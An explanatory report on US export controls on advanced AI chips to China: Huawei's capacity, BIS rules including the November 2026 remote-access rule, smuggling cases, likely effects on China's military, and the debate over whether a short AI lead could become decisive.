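The number of chips is the least certain assumption, and earlier forecasts were too low. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The analysis was still right that the total computing power of Huawei's chips would remain at around 5 per cent of Nvidia's or less, because Nvidia was growing too.

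Forecasts that Chinese companies will supply most of China's AI chips don't show that Chinese factories can meet demand, because Washington and Beijing have both closed the Chinese market to many American chips. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, while the bank UBS, quoted by Hindustan Times, expects them to reach that level for AI processors in 2028.

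### Software and bigger systems

A chip's listed speed is a maximum, and how close a user gets to it depends on the software. SemiAnalysis ran a model on the same Nvidia hardware with two different programs, and one produced nearly five times as much text per second as the other. Huawei's CANN software, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature.

DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek has now been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascends. A strong V5 would be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can train frontier models on a large scale. The training run could also speed up improvements to Huawei's CANN software, because engineers usually find the worst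 software problems during runs of that size.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. On paper, nearly 500 Ascend 950s match a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system links as many as 8,192. But distant chips have to share connections, so data may be delayed while processors wait. The system works best when the software can keep related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well it does this.

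ServerNews reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, designed for training, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Later in the decade, Huawei plans to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Its AI chips will not use the technique until 2030, whereas Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Electricity, construction and efficient models

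China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. American data centres often have to wait for a grid connection, and Fortune (2026) describes decades of underinvestment in the grid as a bottleneck for AI. The United States still has more power available in its data centres, but China may be better placed to expand in the long run, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

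Cheap and plentiful power makes the inefficiency of China's chips less of a handicap. Even if every Ascend chip made in 2026 drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would together need 3 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the capacity China added in 2024. China could therefore power many times more chips than it can get. For now, surplus electricity does little to narrow the gap, but it would matter much more if China's chip output rose tenfold or if a power shortage left American chips unused in warehouses.

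Central planning can get a data centre's site, power line and permit approved sooner in China than in the United States, where Rhodium Group reports a growing backlash against AI data centres. But the building is useful only once there are chips to put in it. American companies also have far more money to spend. Goldman Sachs projected about $764 billion of capital spending in 2026 by the five largest American cloud companies and $102 billion by their main Chinese counterparts, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

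Efficient models help more because they need fewer chips for the same work. Many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model handles each word. This reduces the computation needed, and it suits Huawei's large systems because different parts of the model can run on different chips. American developers can use the same design and read Chinese laboratories' papers on their improvements, so an advantage in efficiency tends not to last.

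Distillation has a larger effect on training. 80,000 Hours likens it to having four times as many chips, which would reduce a 16 to 1 disadvantage in training to about 4 to 1. However, it does not ease the shortage of chips for running models.

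## How do the chip export controls work, and how have they changed?

The United States requires a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and it refuses most applications for the best ones. Since 2022 it has rewritten the rules almost every year, usually after companies found a legal way around the last version. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access, meaning the renting of chips in someone else's data centre.

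### Licences and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. BIS reviews licence applications under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case" review the applicant has a real chance of approval. The US government can therefore change what China may buy just by changing the review policy.

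Since 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are going somewhere else. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions. Suppliers need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, however ordinary. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list, and it can add a company because of the risk it poses, without proof that it broke the law. Companies can get around the list by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change weeks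 later as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's maximum speed by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations a second, so its TPP is the same, and a manufacturer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting a different precision.

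A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Without this test, a company could sell small chips that each fell under the TPP limit and let the customer combine them.

Under the October 2023 rules, the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both bands, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so the H20 could be legal and still run finished models very well.

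### Foreign factories, machines and memory

Nvidia's best chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the item has no American parts and never enters the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly all leading chips.

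Another rule normally applies US controls to a foreign product if at least 25 per cent of its content is American, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. In December 2024, BIS set the minimum at zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single American chip inside one is enough for the controls to apply.

The controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. The first controls, in October 2022, covered equipment for advanced factories. The December 2024 rules extended them to more foreign-made machines and added over 140 companies to the Entity List. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms had been free to buy from South Korea and attach to their own processors. Allied countries can get exemptions, so the controls on Dutch and Japanese machines depend partly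 on what those governments choose to restrict.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2022 Washington mostly restricted named Chinese companies and known military users, so the PLA could still obtain chips through civilian firms and universities. The October 2022 rules covered all of China. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability both to build advanced weapons and to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).

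The 2022 limit applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept nearly all the processing power of the A100 and H100. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, so selling either chip to China required a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS also extended licensing to more than 40 countries to make it harder to send chips through a third country.

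Another gap appeared in 2024, when researchers found TSMC processor dies inside Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but TSMC had made the dies for a different Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging firm showed otherwise.

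The Biden administration's last and broadest measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, came the same month. Chips were reaching China through countries to which they could be exported without a licence, and Chinese companies were renting other chips abroad. The rule would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country, with easier terms for close allies and limits for most others. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced private models. Small buyers could have bought chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

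Nvidia strongly opposed the rule, and many friendly governments disliked being put in the second tier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

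### The H20 and the H200

The earlier rules did not cover Nvidia's H20 chip because they relied on total processing performance (TPP), which does not count memory speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was urging Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns.

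President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
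| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025; Washington agreed to license it again in July |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limit |

The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, so this was a large change rather than a return to the earlier policy. The administration said it would preserve American leadership in AI, an argument close to Nvidia's. It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Nvidia can send China at most one H200 for every two it sells for use in the United States.

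Nvidia has probably shipped far fewer H200s than that cap allows, because Beijing has discouraged purchases of this chip too, but reliable figures are scarce.

### The rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that such rentals could reach a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. BIS responded on 16 November with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), written on 1 December, gives 19 November as the effective date and mentions no later delay, though some early reports said the rule took effect at once.

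The rule applies worldwide outside the United States. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in another embargoed country, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H100s the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That many H100s fill 95 standard servers. Just 334 of the newer B200s would be enough to exceed the limit, according to National Law Review (2026). The limit is less than half the allowance for small buyers under the AI Diffusion Rule.

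The limit is far too low for training a frontier model. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Running finished models is easier to split across sites. An operator could rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers at each of 20 separate sites, 14,000 in all, and stay below the limit at every one. If the operator linked the sites into a single system, BIS would count them together.

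#### What sellers and data centres must do

A company selling chips to a data centre must now get records of how the data centre checks who is renting them, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls the renter. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent chips through a newly created foreign firm.

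A data centre that already owns the chips also needs a licence for the change of use if it later starts renting them to Chinese firms above the threshold. Those already doing so must obtain one within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many it approves.

The rule has two notable gaps. If the exporter files a report, a data centre may provide computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. The rule also does not cover chips rented inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported.

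#### Five more countries, and chip designers

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's summary also lists new terms for the United Arab Emirates that other early summaries leave out.

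The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad. Factories need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised. This could disrupt some companies with no connection to China, including Israeli ones, because designers in Israel do not qualify for automatic authorisation. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review (2026), and BIS could still revise the text.

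#### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also notes that BIS supported a bill to give it power over cloud services, which suggests that the agency thought it needed a new law.

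The best defence is that BIS is regulating the chips, not the service. American export law already covers transfers within a foreign country, and BIS treats a switch to a forbidden use as a transfer. The argument is fairly convincing for new shipments, since exporters have long had to consider how a buyer will use their goods. It is weaker for a Malaysian company that already owns its chips and merely takes on another customer. A court challenge would still be difficult, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

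BIS has also claimed that some rentals were illegal all along. It now reads its 2023 rule as covering chips supplied to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Much of the rental business in South-East Asia grew on the assumption that the rule did not cover such chips.

#### Who wanted the rule

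Commerce announced that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule, a highly unusual statement about a regulation issued in its own name. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a Council on Foreign Relations fellow says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So BIS must now decide licence applications under a policy for which it had little enthusiasm.

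Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Beijing called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Trump met Xi on the day the rule took effect, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain the two countries' truce.

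### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smuggling is undisputedly illegal, and it puts the chips in China, whereas chips rented in Malaysia stay there. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. The same day, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

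In March 2026, in a much larger case, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They did not charge Super Micro itself. The charges remain allegations unless they are proven in court.

A case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia, led to a change in policy. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it obeys US export rules.

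Officials have confirmed less. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), confirms that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating.

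On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. In its notice, Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which found no reports of criminal charges. One of the seven is Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. It had paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The payment is evidence of renting on a huge scale but doesn't show that anyone smuggled chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

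Commerce took 17 months to list Megaspeed after Nvidia cut it off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to act sooner, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and it had also held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions, according to CNA.

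The scandal also weakened Jensen Huang, the main opponent of tighter rules. He resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the affair had called into question Huang's case for selling chips to China. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November after deciding that he posed no security risk. Nvidia announced a new board committee on export controls at the same time, and an independent inquiry continues, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

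### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the legal doubt about remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS once supported. The House has passed the bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, but the Senate has not.

Senators have proposals of their own, according to The Korea Times. One would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, so a president would find it harder to make another decision like the H200 one alone. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips after export. A third would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

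## Do the chip controls slow China's military?

The controls probably delay China's most advanced AI models by some months, and so delay the military tools that depend on them. They have less effect on how many copies of a model the PLA can run. They barely affect the small, specialised systems that find ships in satellite images or steer drones, because those need few chips.

### What 750 chips can train

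Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s abroad, just under the limit in the November rule. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. If the company trains a model for 90 days at 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, which is a normal rate, the total is:

750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The rented chips would supply about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a two-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Comparing the number of chips gives a similar result. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000, probably A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s.

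However, developers can now train a better model than GPT-4 with a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, which was released in December 2024 and beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. The 750 chips could do that much work in about four months. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that training frontier models takes more and more computing power, while reaching any given level of ability takes less over time. A fixed limit on rented chips will therefore allow better models each year, though they should still trail the frontier.

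Image recognition models need far less computing power to train. ResNet-50, a standard model from 2015 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or roughly two hours on one H100. Meta's Segment Anything (2023), which can outline almost any object in a picture, took about 68 hours to train on 256 A100s, or about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. In 90 days the 750 H100s could repeat that training run about 300 times. Even the sixteen H100s that one PLA laboratory tried to buy could do it in two weeks. A military version would also need thousands of labelled pictures of warships, radars and missile launchers, which are harder for the PLA to get than the chips.

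### Running many copies at once

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it ran a large model on about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, which generated 168 billion tokens a day for its users. At 20 tokens a second per user, that is enough to answer nearly 100,000 people at the same time.

Newer models are larger, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, read much more text than chatbots do. If running 100,000 agents took ten times as many chips, the PLA would need about 18,000. That is less than half a per cent of the computing power available to China, and Beijing could give the armed forces priority over other users. Ten million agents, perhaps working on weapons research and hacking, would need 1.8 million chips at the same rate, or about 40 per cent of the total. A shortage would then force Beijing to choose between military and civilian users.

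The PLA is unlikely to run secret work on rented chips in Malaysia. The remote access rule would affect the PLA indirectly, by pushing Alibaba and other companies to compete with it for chips inside China.

| Military use | What it needs | Effect of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets in images or sonar data | A few chips and good data | Almost none |
| Steering a drone after its radio link fails | A small chip in each drone, far below the TPP limits | Almost none |
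| Translating, summarising and drafting for staff | An open-weight model and up to a few thousand chips | Small |
| Simulating weapons and radar signatures | Dozens to thousands of chips | Higher costs and some delay |
| The most advanced cyber attacks | A frontier model | Probably months of delay |
| Research by millions of AI agents | Millions of chips and a very strong model | Large while the shortage lasts |

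### The delay to frontier models

The new American rule could delay some Chinese developers' models. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a source in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, but Hindustan Times reported that Tencent's president has said publicly that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down.

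The chip controls threaten small AI laboratories most. Tencent and Alibaba have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and need new models to attract investors. The PLA builds tools on DeepSeek's open-weight models, so if these smaller companies stop making progress, the PLA will get better free models more slowly.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese firms reach a given amount of computing power in clusters large enough for frontier training. Stopping ten percentage points more of rented computing power adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline estimate of six months therefore implies that Washington stops roughly half of the rented computing power. Chinese models would probably be delayed less, since Chinese developers can still learn from American developers.

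Enforcement is the largest unknown. The company that runs the two biggest data centres in Johor gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Much of that business could continue if officials apply the exemption for recommendation systems broadly. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the exemption could be a very large loophole.

Chinese companies are also considering renting data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms, industry insiders told Hindustan Times. The rule also requires a licence when a foreign firm outside the United States uses remote access to train a model for a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

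The US could undo some of the delay through its own export licensing. US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), though approval does not mean Nvidia delivered them. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

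### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls think the next few years matter most. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked governments to stop smuggling, unauthorised distillation and sales of advanced chips to China. NDTV quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies argue that America has limited time before recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build stronger AI. They add that American developers can risk slowing down for safety only if Chinese developers do too.

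The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank without Anthropic's commercial stake, makes a similar argument. It calls computing power the likely decisive factor and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. It thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

The Institute for Progress estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that if Nvidia could sell China unlimited H200s, the American advantage in computing power would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The figure depends on how many chips China bought and how far developers moved to 4-bit arithmetic, which favours Nvidia's newer chips. The institute also warned that making H200s for China could use up memory and factory capacity needed for better chips at home.

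The historian Chris Miller thinks events have proved the 2022 controls right. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, he argues that privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead, and he notes that defence and intelligence systems use such chips too. But his evidence covers the AI industry rather than armed forces.

### The case for selling chips

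Jensen Huang says the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he wrote in remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December, quoted in IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. In his view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips, set its own standards and then expand abroad. He accepts that national security should decide which exports governments allow.

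Huang also argues that Chinese companies will come to depend on American technology if they can buy it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). That dependence would give Washington leverage. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

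The leverage argument is weak for the H200, because Beijing has kept most companies from buying it. It is stronger for rented chips, because Chinese developers used American chips abroad on a large scale and came to rely on them, which is why the November rule hurts. Threatening to cut off that access might have been more useful in negotiations than actually doing it, but Washington would have had to let Chinese developers train better models in the meantime.

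Some critics of the controls do not sell chips. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points to costs for American exporters and to foreign rivals that can take their customers. It also cites DeepSeek as a sign that Chinese developers can adapt, but DeepSeek is poor evidence for that because it trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which the first controls allowed.

### Beijing's view

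China's government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back the whole country. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to the state-run Global Times (2026). The commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said China wants Washington to remove such "containment measures" if it wants to cooperate on AI, in comments reported by NDTV.

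The rule applies to every company headquartered in China, even those with no connection to the PLA. It is also likely to hurt commercial AI more than the simple drones and image-recognition systems that the PLA could use soonest. That fits Beijing's description of the rule better than it fits a narrow military purpose. American officials reply that military–civil fusion makes it impossible to supply one side of the Chinese economy without helping the other. The PLA's interest in DeepSeek supports their argument in the case of language models. Both descriptions can be true, because limiting China's future military power through its AI industry means holding back that industry.

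### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compares two American policies by projecting the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 under each. It makes two projections for each policy, one where China struggles to expand chip production and one where it succeeds.

In the first scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

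| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would have half as much computing power. By 2030, Chinese factories matter at least as much as American policy, because strong output would cut the ratio under strict enforcement from 17 to 5. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent policy between strict enforcement and the looser alternative, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

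Huang argues that strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking succeed and that managed access would keep it weak. Even if he is right, the ratio in the table would be 5 to 1 in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. His argument therefore depends on what happens after 2030, when a China with strong chip factories, unlike a dependent one, could keep narrowing the gap and sell its chips to other countries.

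### Did the controls cause Chinese self-reliance?

China's drive to make its own chips began well before the export controls of October 2022. In 2014 Beijing set up a state fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. The following year its *Made in China 2025* plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. The controls therefore did not start the drive, though a sharp acceleration after October 2022 would suggest that they contributed to it.

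A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The second was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third 69 per cent larger than the second. Spending was therefore already rising before the controls, and it rose somewhat faster after them. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List a few months before the second fund. Only the 2014 fund and the 2015 plan clearly came before the American campaign against Chinese technology companies.

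China's best-known chip breakthrough also began before the controls. *High Technology Competition* recounts how Huawei surprised analysts in August 2023 with a phone containing an advanced 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. But in July 2022, three months before the controls, the research firm TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

The controls had a clearer effect on Chinese customers. Chinese AI companies previously had little reason to accept Huawei's slower chips and weaker software. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, argues that Washington's repeated policy changes taught Chinese planners not to rely on American chips. Shanghai and other cities have begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from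 Chinese suppliers.

The November rule had a similar effect within weeks. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and services in 2027. It may now shift up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting spending to Chinese suppliers, though none of the three has settled on an amount.

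For now, Chinese chipmakers can't make enough chips to meet that demand. More customers bring Huawei money for research, but not the memory or better chipmaking machines it needs. Sanders therefore considers the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important. If China gets around those controls or builds good machines of its own, its factories could fill the new orders with many more chips, and Huang's warning would be much harder to dismiss.

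## Could a short lead in AI become a decisive military advantage?

A decisive advantage is a military lead so large that the other side could no longer resist or deter an attack. A lead of a few months in AI could become decisive only if AI research sped up very sharply and the rival had no time to respond. AI sped up AI research in 2026, but the evidence doesn't yet show acceleration on that scale. Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because a country that has them could still destroy its enemy's cities after losing every conventional battle.

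### The argument

The argument that a short lead could become decisive starts with AI taking over more of the work of AI research, which would make models improve faster. The country where this happened first would pull further ahead, and its models would design new weapons or break into enemy networks. The other side would be too far behind to develop a defense before the leader used these capabilities.

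Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest claims for a short lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. He compared it to the advantage that American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. He later founded an investment fund focused on AI.

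Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help to make smarter AI. In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He wanted developers to slow down, but only by as much as the American lead over China allows. If Chinese projects pulled ahead, he warned, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, in a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*

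In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he doesn't want the United States to win by letting AI improve itself as fast as possible. He called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. His main aim is to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up, but the risk of a Chinese lead limits how far he thinks American developers can slow down.

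Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he was at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November ahead of the company's planned share sale, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. A speed limit would also constrain Anthropic, although one critic said that such rules would protect the companies rich enough to comply. President Trump opposes a slowdown but seems to share the belief behind the argument. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

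### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, but writing code is only part of research. If coding once took up a third of a researcher's time and AI now did all of it instantly, research would go only one and a half times as fast.

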